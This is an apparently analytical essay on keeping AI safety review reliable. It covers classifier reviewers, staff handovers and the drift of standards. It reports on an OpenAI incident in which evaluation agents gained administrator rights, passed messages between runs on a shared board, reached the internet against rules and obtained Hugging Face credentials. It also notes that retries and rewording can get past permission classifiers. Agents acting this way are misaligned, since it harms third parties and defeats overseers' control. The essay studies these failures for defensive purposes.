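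Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen every image. However, using two screeners doubles the work, which an overloaded team can rarely take on.

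### Models as reviewers

Fatigue doesn't affect model-based reviewers. In Anthropic's study with the 1,053 testers, its classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and the rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

The classifier does worse on a less artificial test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an earlier version judged real commands from the company's own staff. A quick check that errs towards blocking runs first, and a slower check with written reasoning then reviews whatever the first one flags. Together, the two checks blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary commands but let through 17 percent of 52 commands in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 such commands, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

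In most of the misses staff examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Such an error is bias more than noise, and it will recur for every user who gives a similar instruction.

Neither post reports whether the classifier gives the same verdict each time on the same command. Language models often answer the same prompt differently, even with random sampling turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a Qwen model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the system. Batch size slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds, so a model's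 answer can depend on how busy its server is. When He's team made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The original answers differed mainly in wording, so a yes-or-no verdict should vary much less, except in borderline cases.

Rewording is a bigger problem because it can't be fixed in the server. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, asked eight models to find security flaws in code. Renaming functions or variables could make leading models answer wrongly in 26 percent of cases, and adding library functions did so in 17 percent. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still good. A security team could take 50 past cases, run each ten times unchanged and ten times with different names and phrasing,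 and count the cases where the verdict changes.

Even a small amount of noise matters if an agent can try again. If a classifier blocks a dangerous action 90 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will get through 27 percent of the time. Anthropic's system limits retries by stopping the agent from continuing on its own after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

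Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They may do this better if the classifier handles the routine decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests, but 39 percent of whole plans the agent presents for approval.

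## Handovers and staff turnover

A rested reviewer with a short queue can still make bad decisions if she has just taken over the work. Her predecessor may have known things that are not on the form, and she is unlikely to ask about what she has never heard of.

### What people take with them

People can follow a rule without knowing the reason for it, so the reason is easily lost. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book about high-reliability organisations, retells a story about an army gun crew whose drill included a step that nobody could explain. A veteran of the First World War recognised that one of the men was holding the horses, which were no longer there. The story may be folklore, and keeping a useless step like this one does little harm, but dropping a useful step is more dangerous. Suppose a company forbids separate tests to share a software server, and everyone who remembers why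 has left. A new manager might drop the rule to save money, unaware that agents once used such a server to exchange messages.

Knowledge of past exceptions disappears in the same way. A reviewer who has twice refused a contractor for requesting far more access than his work required will read his third request carefully, but her replacement won't know about the refusals and will see only a request that looks reasonable.

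Experienced responders also have a sense of which signals matter. For example, one may know that a monitor raises a false alarm every Monday, when a backup runs, so the same alarm on a Thursday deserves attention. People rarely write this knowledge down, partly because they don't notice they have it.

### Shifts, transfers and replacements

In a shift handover, an on-call engineer passes an open alert to the colleague who relieves her. They do the same job and can talk to each other, so the main danger is that she doesn't mention something, such as an explanation she has already ruled out or a check she promised to make at midnight.

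When a case moves between teams, each team may notice different things. A researcher might report that some agents are collaborating oddly, and regard this as a finding about the models' behaviour. A security engineer who receives the report may look for stolen credentials, find none and close the case. The handover may also never happen, because there is no shift change at which the teams have to talk.

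When somebody leaves for good, most of her cases are already closed, so nobody hands them over. Questions about them come up months later, when a similar case appears and she is no longer there to answer.

### OpenAI's alerts from May to July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lets readers follow one problem through several groups of staff. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using the message board on the company's package server. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. The report doesn't say how the team interpreted these observations or whether it told the company's incident responders.

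A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff then advised that the hacking evaluation need not stop. They knew that its agents were using the message board and moving through the network. It is unclear whether they knew that the company's agents had reached the internet a month earlier, which would have given them reason to doubt that the environment was closed. They also didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the previous day, because responders found no evidence of this until July.

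The server failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the failure found the compromise, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Engineers then closed the weaknesses they had found. The clearest loss of information was between on-call staff, who had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who still did not know about it. These leaders also did not grasp the significance of communication between agents.

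Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Staff knew that agents had compromised a server and that engineers had repaired it, so they could reasonably have thought the problem was over. If leaders had understood that agents in separate runs were passing on what they learned, they would have had reason to ask about the agents as well as the server. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

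Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders back to the same evaluation, and about five and a half hours later they began stopping the active runs. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. They found the connection on 20 July by combining evidence that the two companies had held separately. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among some saved files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

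How OpenAI classified the Hugging Face incident may have affected who looked at it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. By 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, it had concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security engineer who finds a compromised server will naturally repair it, whereas an alignment researcher given the same case might have asked why the agents were cooperating at all.

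### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI said that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios was harsher, reporting in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, attributes a stronger claim to OpenAI than the company made. An earlier response might have prevented the breach, or it might have closed one route while the agents found another, as happened with the repairs in early July.

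The importance of the 27 June alert is clear in hindsight, but the on-call staff didn't know it at the time, and agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the staff overlooked the danger, considered it acceptable or lacked the facts from May.

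A noise audit could help separate these explanations. The organiser would mix the evidence available on 27 June with other alerts from that month, leave out what happened next, and ask several responders what they would do. OpenAI's own responders know the story, so the organiser would have to recruit people from elsewhere and disguise the case. If most of them also let the test continue, the fault probably lay in the criteria or the missing information, and different staff would have made the same choice.

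What happened in July is harder to excuse as obvious only in hindsight, because the leaders' own on-call staff had already found the message board and only had to tell them. OpenAI's new escalation triggers and 30-minute pause rule don't guarantee that a responder will hear what another team saw a month before.

### A handover programme in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a remedy for poor shift handovers among junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The doctors learned to cover five points, whose initials spell I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

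The researchers counted errors for six months before the programme and for the same six months afterwards, so that seasonal illnesses would not distort the comparison. Nurses searched 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each possible error without knowing which period it came from. Errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and harm from preventable errors fell by 30 percent. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the change.

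The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the improvement. But harm that no handover could have prevented stayed at about the same level, which suggests the researchers weren't simply finding fewer problems. The two doctors agreed only moderately on how to classify cases (kappa 0.44 to 0.47), but this is unlikely to have favoured either period, since they didn't know which period each case came from. The nurses did know, and could have searched less thoroughly after the programme.

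The benefit was also uneven. One hospital's rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction is about 17 percent. Three hospitals had no significant improvement in errors, although handovers improved at all nine. Medication errors, which made up nearly half of all errors at the start, hardly changed.

As with the infection programme in Michigan, nobody can tell which part of the handover programme was effective. The doctors attended a two-hour workshop and a practice session, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. A company that only prints the five headings on a form would be trying something the study did not test.

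### The same five points for a security alert

In this invented example, an evening responder hands an open alert to a night responder at 20:00 on 14 May.

| Element | What the evening responder passes on |
|---|---|
| Severity | Serious and unresolved. The test is still running |
| Summary | Since 16:10, agents in test 12 have been leaving files for each other on a shared server. None has reached the internet. The data team saw something similar three weeks ago |
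| Action list | The night responder checks by 22:00 whether agents in other tests can read the files |
| What to expect and what to do | More files are likely. If agents from another test join in, or any agent gets outside, stop the test first and then call the research lead |
| Repeated back | "It's still running. I check the other tests by ten, and I stop it if anyone else joins or anything gets out" |

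The contingency plan is probably the part of a handover that helps consistency most. The evening responder, who has studied the evidence, sets the condition for stopping, so her colleague only has to recognise it at three in the morning. If the colleague repeats the points back, she can correct misunderstandings before she leaves.

I-PASS is designed for handovers where somebody is waiting to take over. OpenAI's internal team had no shift change that would have required it to tell anyone what it saw in May. For transfers between teams, a company could add a rule that the sender stays responsible for the case, even after messaging a shared mailbox, until a named person on the other team accepts it.

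### How aircraft carriers cope with constant turnover

Better shift handovers don't help when the person who knew the answer left a year ago. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US Navy aircraft carriers, where half the officers change every year and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. The crews are young and largely inexperienced, yet they land jets on a short, moving runway with very few serious accidents.

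One reason is that people leave gradually, so newcomers nearly always join others who know the ship. Many of the Navy's chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists, also spend long careers in one specialty and move between similar ships. Many officers bring experience from other carriers.

Training never stops, even while the ship is deployed. Everyone except the most junior crew members both teaches and learns. A typical lieutenant commander is mastering his own job, training his juniors and learning the job he expects to hold next.

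Roles on an aircraft carrier also overlap. Before each landing, crew members adjust four engines that control the cables that stop the aircraft. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening as others call out the settings, and they know enough about each other's jobs to notice a wrong setting. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking person on deck must halt flight operations if he sees a danger, and the Navy doesn't punish him if he is wrong.

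Rochlin and colleagues call sailors' written procedures "the book of historical errors" because they forbid actions that have gone badly before. The procedures give little guidance on how to do the job well, so sailors learn the rest at sea.

Training a crew takes time. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks were visibly higher. Turnover also often causes good ideas to disappear before other crews adopt them. Even so, the researchers credit turnover with much of the Navy's reliability, because newcomers keep questioning old habits and the crew has less chance to become complacent. An AI company with similar turnover but without such training shouldn't expect the same benefit.

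The study is observational and doesn't compare these carriers with badly run ones, so it can't show which practices matter most. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations may not represent the rest of a ship. The Enterprise itself ran aground off San Diego, which Rochlin and colleagues think may have been partly due to an unusually demanding exercise. Carrier crews also repeat the same task thousands of times, so their experience is more relevant to alerts and access requests than to releases.

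Some of the practices would still be easy to copy. A new responder could share shifts with an experienced one for a month. A manager could stagger job changes so that no shift is made up only of newcomers, and could have each reviewer learn one neighbouring job well enough to notice mistakes in it.

### Research on organisational forgetting

Economists call the loss of skill that a firm had gained through experience organisational forgetting. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance companies and found that skill was lost both because experienced workers left and because the skills of those who stayed decayed. They estimate that turnover had twice the effect of skill decay. If the two effects add up, a third of the loss would have occurred even if nobody had left. Good records can therefore solve only part of the problem, because even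 long-serving staff need to rehearse tasks they seldom do.

Other research suggests that forgetting can be slight. Thompson (2007) re-examined archive records of American shipbuilding during the Second World War and found that the rate of forgetting was much lower than earlier studies had reported, and may have been zero. A company shouldn't assume a standard rate of loss, but it can measure its own by giving new reviewers the cases their predecessors decided.

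An organisation can also lose interest in safety while keeping its skills. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, describes firms that alternate between learning and forgetting after serious errors. The study covered 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*. UT Austin's *study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) lists employee turnover, reorganisation, new executives and long periods without a serious error among the causes of forgetting. A reorganisation can therefore do some of the same damage as a wave of resignations, even if nobody leaves.

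### Decision records and case libraries

A decision record is a short dated note of what somebody decided, on what evidence and why. It is written for a reader who wasn't there. The night responder in the earlier example might leave this one:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 14 May, 23:10. Test 12 may continue overnight |
| Decided by | The night responder, by name, after a call to the research lead |
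| Known | Agents in test 12 leave files for each other on a shared server. The logs show no outside connection |
| Not known | Whether agents in other tests can read the files |
| Reason | The server holds nothing sensitive, and the live monitor passed its check this morning |
| What would change the decision | Agents from another test take part, or any agent reaches the internet |
| Similar cases | The data team's note of 23 April |

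On 9 June, a responder in another office gets an alert about test 31. The alert looks minor on its own. She searches the records for agents that share files, finds this record and checks the server again. Agents from both tests are now using the server. That meets the condition in the record, so she stops both tests and calls the head of security.

The record shows exactly what evidence the night responder had during the test in May. A reader might use it to argue that he should have stopped the test, given what he didn't know. It also protects him from being judged on what people learned later.

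A case library is a collection of the most instructive records. It works best if people can search it by what happened, since someone in another team won't know which group handled an earlier case. The library needs access limits because it describes the company's weaknesses. Its owner also has to add what happened after each decision and mark the decisions the company no longer stands by. Otherwise, dozens of reviewers can end up following one bad decision as a precedent.

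The carrier study supports such libraries only indirectly. The Navy had formal procedures for sharing successful innovations, but sailors spread lessons mainly by moving between ships and telling stories. A record is unlikely to replace a conversation with an experienced colleague, but it is still available after the colleague leaves.

### Calibrating new reviewers

Calibration brings a new reviewer's judgements into line with a shared standard. She could start with 20 cases from the library, including some that should have been refused, and decide each one before seeing the original answer. A senior colleague then goes through the differences with her.

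Suppose a new reviewer matches the original decision in 16 of 20 past cases. Twenty cases are too few for a pass mark, because her long-run agreement could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 percent. The four differences are more informative. If she approved all four requests and her predecessors refused them, she may be more lenient in general. If all four involve contractors, she has probably misread one rule, or nobody has explained it to her. She may also be right, so the senior colleague should be prepared to correct the library of past cases.

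For the first few weeks on live cases, a newcomer could write down her own decision before she hears her colleague's, as in a noise audit.

### Many newcomers at once

In the security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Because so many people were new to their roles at the same time, the situation resembled an aircraft carrier after a major refit more than ordinary turnover.

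Helping that many newcomers takes a lot of experienced colleagues' time. If each of the 150 engineers needed five hours of help in the first week, the total would be 750 hours, equivalent to almost 19 experienced people working full time that week.

Anthropic set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before its members returned to their previous jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. Such criteria stop people from leaving work half-finished because a fixed end date has arrived. Anthropic's account doesn't list the criteria, so it is unclear whether they covered knowledge as well as tasks. A team could meet its target by installing a new control, then disband with nobody left who understands the settings. To prevent this, the criteria could require a permanent owner for each control, a record of each exception still open, and a demonstration that the owner can run the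 control without help.

The reassignment may have had lasting benefits too. Product engineers know how the products work, and those who went back took some knowledge of security with them. But the plan overlooked evaluations, and extra staff couldn't make up for that gap.

Neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's incident report gives turnover figures for security or safety teams, so readers can't tell from them how much knowledge either company loses in a normal year. A company can estimate its own loss from its turnover rate. If 20 percent of its reviewers leave each year, about half of those who were there when it wrote a rule will remain after three years, compared with about a fifth if 40 percent leave each year. A manager could also track the share of each month's decisions made by people with less than six months in the job, and add experienced staff to any shift where that share is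 high.

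## How standards slip over the years

A security team's standards can slip even when its staff stay the same, because practice can drift from the written rule a little at a time. Someone departs from the rule for a sensible reason, and no harm follows. The departure comes to seem normal, and the next reviewer compares a new request with what colleagues last accepted instead of with the rule.

Suppose a rule allows a hacking test only if the live monitor stops a planted breach within 60 seconds. One day the monitor takes 72 seconds, the reviewer lets the test run anyway, and nothing goes wrong. If each later exception allows 20 percent more time than the one before, the sixth allows 179 seconds, even though each reviewer made only a small change to what was last accepted.

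A noise audit wouldn't reveal this. The reviewers would agree with each other, because they would all have moved in the same direction.

### The O-rings of the space shuttle

The best-known study of drift is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan called the process that led to the launch the normalisation of deviance.

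The shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. The design assumed that the gas would never damage the rings. The report of the presidential commission on the accident (1986) shows how far NASA moved from that assumption:

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main O-ring by 0.053 inches | Looked for a fix in the putty that shielded the joint, and kept flying |
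| February 1984 | More erosion | Accepted it, because in tests a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past main rings after unusually cold weather | Accepted the risk for the next flight, partly because a second ring backed up the first |
| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal, and its backup was eroded too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every launch that followed |

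The argument about the backup ring was weak even by NASA's own rules. In December 1982 the agency had reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, and it then waived the requirement for one.

Vaughan found that each round followed the same steps. A sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review started from the damage NASA had already accepted. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

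This happened without anyone being reckless. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that no one was playing Russian roulette, because the engineers' analysis and the later successful flights had convinced them that the joint was safe. Vaughan's later essay *System Effects* adds that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so damaged O-rings did not look like the warning they seem in retrospect. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers warned about the cold before the last launch but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

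The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 24 successes in a row are compatible with a risk of almost 12 percent per flight.

NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, even though its staff knew the story of Challenger well. Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about one in ten of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and the shuttles had always returned.

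Vaughan's study explains how drift can work, but it can't show how common drift is. She chose the programme because it ended in disaster, and many organisations accept small faults for years without a disaster. Engineers also have to revise their views when they get new test results, but NASA's reviews lacked a fixed point of comparison. At a review in 1985, the engineers could have compared the latest damage with the original requirement of no erosion. They could also have written down beforehand how much damage would stop the next launch.

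### Cost and workload

Vaughan's account concerns how people interpret warnings. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily practice as a point inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if its practice crosses one, gives its staff more work than they can bear if it crosses another, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

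Managers push practice away from the financial boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures are constant, and people notice at once when they save money or time. Together, these pressures push practice towards the boundary where accidents happen, which nobody can see. The reviewer who cleared her queue by spending a sixth less time on each request was moving towards that boundary.

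Extra layers of protection can make the boundary of safe practice even harder to see. If a company has a sealed sandbox and a live monitor, an engineer who neglects the monitor sees no consequences as long as the sandbox holds. Another engineer may neglect the sandbox because she trusts the monitor. Rasmussen pointed out that people in such positions may each be acting reasonably given what they know, and that one more ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour may then be enough to cause an accident.

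He thought safety campaigns would work only while managers kept them up, because the opposing pressures never stop. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to recognise it. Planting a breach in a sandbox each week does some of this, because it can show an engineer that her monitor has failed before a real breach by an agent does.

The model explains why telling people to be careful rarely works for long if the careful way takes twice the time. But it is only qualitative. It doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift, and after an accident people can make almost any history fit it.

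### SUBSAFE

The US Navy has run one of the longest efforts to resist these pressures. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Committee on Science in October 2003 that workers had tested 145 of the submarine's pipe joints with ultrasound during its last overhaul and found about 14 percent below standard. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints and went back to sea with most of them untested.

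The Navy started its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, that December. The programme aims only to keep water out of the submarine and make sure the crew can bring it to the surface if water gets in. It doesn't cover the reactor, the weapons or fires. This narrow scope keeps the rules short enough to enforce strictly, but other dangers need their own programmes. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine Miami in dry dock, and the Navy scrapped it.

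SUBSAFE requires objective quality evidence, the Navy's term for a statement of fact that rests on observations, measurements or tests and that somebody else can verify. For a welded joint, that means the record of its ultrasound test rather than an experienced welder's opinion that the joint is sound. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the work as uncertified, however good it may be.

The programme also separates authority, so that the person under pressure to save money can't move Rasmussen's boundary. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can't approve a departure from the technical standard. An independent technical authority decides which options are acceptable, and the manager chooses among them. A separate safety and quality office checks that both have followed the rules.

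Staff repeat their SUBSAFE training, which includes the story of Thresher, every year. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) how the training keeps the loss vivid for people who weren't born when it happened. The Navy doesn't rely on training alone. In the mid-1980s it reviewed whether the programme had kept its discipline, and afterwards set up an independent office for submarine safety and quality.

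Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about 20 over 60 years.

The difference is too large to be luck, but other changes might explain it. Many of the early losses involved small, primitive boats, and the Navy has since improved its steel, navigation, crew training and rescue methods. No comparable fleet went without SUBSAFE, so nobody can separate its effect from that of these other changes. Scorpion is weak evidence too, because it is a single case and experts still disagree about why it sank.

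Objective evidence can also be false. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma that cast steel for submarine hulls, falsified strength tests from 1985 to 2017. The Navy had records that appeared to meet its requirements. An organisation that requires test results therefore also needs someone to repeat the tests occasionally.

### Changing a rule openly

A standard drifts when practice changes but the written rule does not. In an open revision, someone with the authority to change the rule does so on a known date and says why. Exceptions that never expire fall between the two, because each has a record but nobody decided to change the rule.

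Openly revising a standard can lower it as much as drift can. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed. It then extended the interval to six months. Changing a rule right after breaking it resembles what NASA did, but Anthropic disclosed the breach and said it made the change because the short interval forced teams to rush and produced worse tests. Readers can disagree with that reason or check whether later tests improved, which they couldn't have done if the tests had simply got later each time.

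### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records five versions in less than five months:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Complete rewrite, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
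| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated research; statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Another change to the automated-research threshold; fewer staff must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports |

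The rewrite changed the company's best-known promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did.

Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has committed to delaying "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

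Neither commitment covers the case in which a competitor is close behind and has weak protections, though Anthropic considers that case likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is coherent, but every company in a race can make it, and its strength depends on how much good the careful company does by staying at the frontier.

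Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a charge by one critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic's new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the release of Mythos and filtering biology questions very aggressively. These show that Anthropic can be cautious without a rule that requires it. But outsiders can't tell from them what the company will do next time, and the main use of a commitment is to let them know that.

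Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his own view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset, but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this view, the old promise was weaker than it sounded. This is a better argument that the new wording is honest than that it is safe. The embarrassment of breaking a promise can restrain a company, and withdrawing the promise removes that restraint unless the company would have broken it anyway.

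### Two reworded thresholds

Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, added in March 2025, originally covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical or biological weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19. Since version 3.3 of the policy, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do the whole job, from design to release, without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

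It is hard to tell whether the new wording is stricter than the 2025 wording. A model that halved the time a state programme's specialists needed would probably have crossed the old threshold, but it might not cross the new one because the programme would still need its specialists. A model that let a private team manage without a specialist would cross the new threshold, even though the old one was about states. In the changelog, Anthropic says only that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about, and doesn't explain which models would now be assessed differently.

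The automated-research threshold is explained more clearly, so a reader can apply it to new cases. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Version 3.4 also covers the case where AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and still do, but would now improve by only 5 without AI tools. The tools have doubled the pace, but the threshold isn't crossed because progress is no faster than it was. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating.

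*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because its test is whether the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Waiting for proof would also be risky, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmarks show it.

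People who looked at much the same evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Zinner notes that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought in November that it seemed to have been crossed. An estimate of 1.97 is so close to the threshold of 2 that a small change in method could move a company across it.

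It is also unclear whether the decision triggers Anthropic's delay commitments, which apply once the company has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that meets the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or when it expects them. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

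### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it published the new version with a summary of the changes and reasons for several of them. For example, it stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework, and explained that it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and the instructions that govern its models' behaviour.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compared the two versions and pointed out that the company had also dropped a general requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The summary didn't mention this. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but a reader who relied on the summary would not have known to ask about it.

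### How to check a revision

The remedy for an incomplete summary is to publish every version with the differences marked, as Anthropic does for most of its revisions. But each comparison shows only the latest changes. Someone who reads only the changes from version 3.3 to 3.4 won't learn about the lost pause commitment. NASA's reviewers could likewise see how each flight differed from the one before. A company should therefore also compare its current rule with the original.

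The reasons for changing a standard should be specific enough that someone could show they are wrong. Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals has some good examples. In one dated entry, Anthropic explains that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. An outside expert can dispute that much more easily than a reason like "to better track the threat model".

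It also helps to keep the old wording. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves each former goal as the company first wrote it. One goal from February was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters using a method that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, after comparing its automated system with the programme's results against its biological weapons filters from April to September. Because the original text is still available, readers can see that the goal also covered chemical weapons and ask whether the comparison did.

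The most informative check is to judge old cases again under the new rule. Suppose a company rewrites its criteria for hazardous tests and applies them to 40 past requests:

| | New rule approves | New rule refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule approved | 28 | 0 |
| Old rule refused | 6 | 6 |

All six changes are toward approval, though the company may describe the new rule as a clarification. If the rule were equally likely to move a case either way, all six would go the same way only about 3 percent of the time. The new rule may still be better, since the old one may have been too strict, but someone now has to defend it on those grounds, with six real cases to discuss.

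Anthropic's policy partly guards against slipping standards. Each Risk Report covers all the company's public models and discusses whether they have crossed the current thresholds. The policy doesn't require a report to also assess the models against the thresholds as previously worded, which would take one extra column for the novel-weapons threshold. The corrected risk rating for February shows that the company is willing to revisit an old judgement.

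### Can any organisation stay safe for long?

SUBSAFE and the carrier crews suggest that an organisation can resist drift for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that this is possible everywhere. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them.

Perrow argues that if a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

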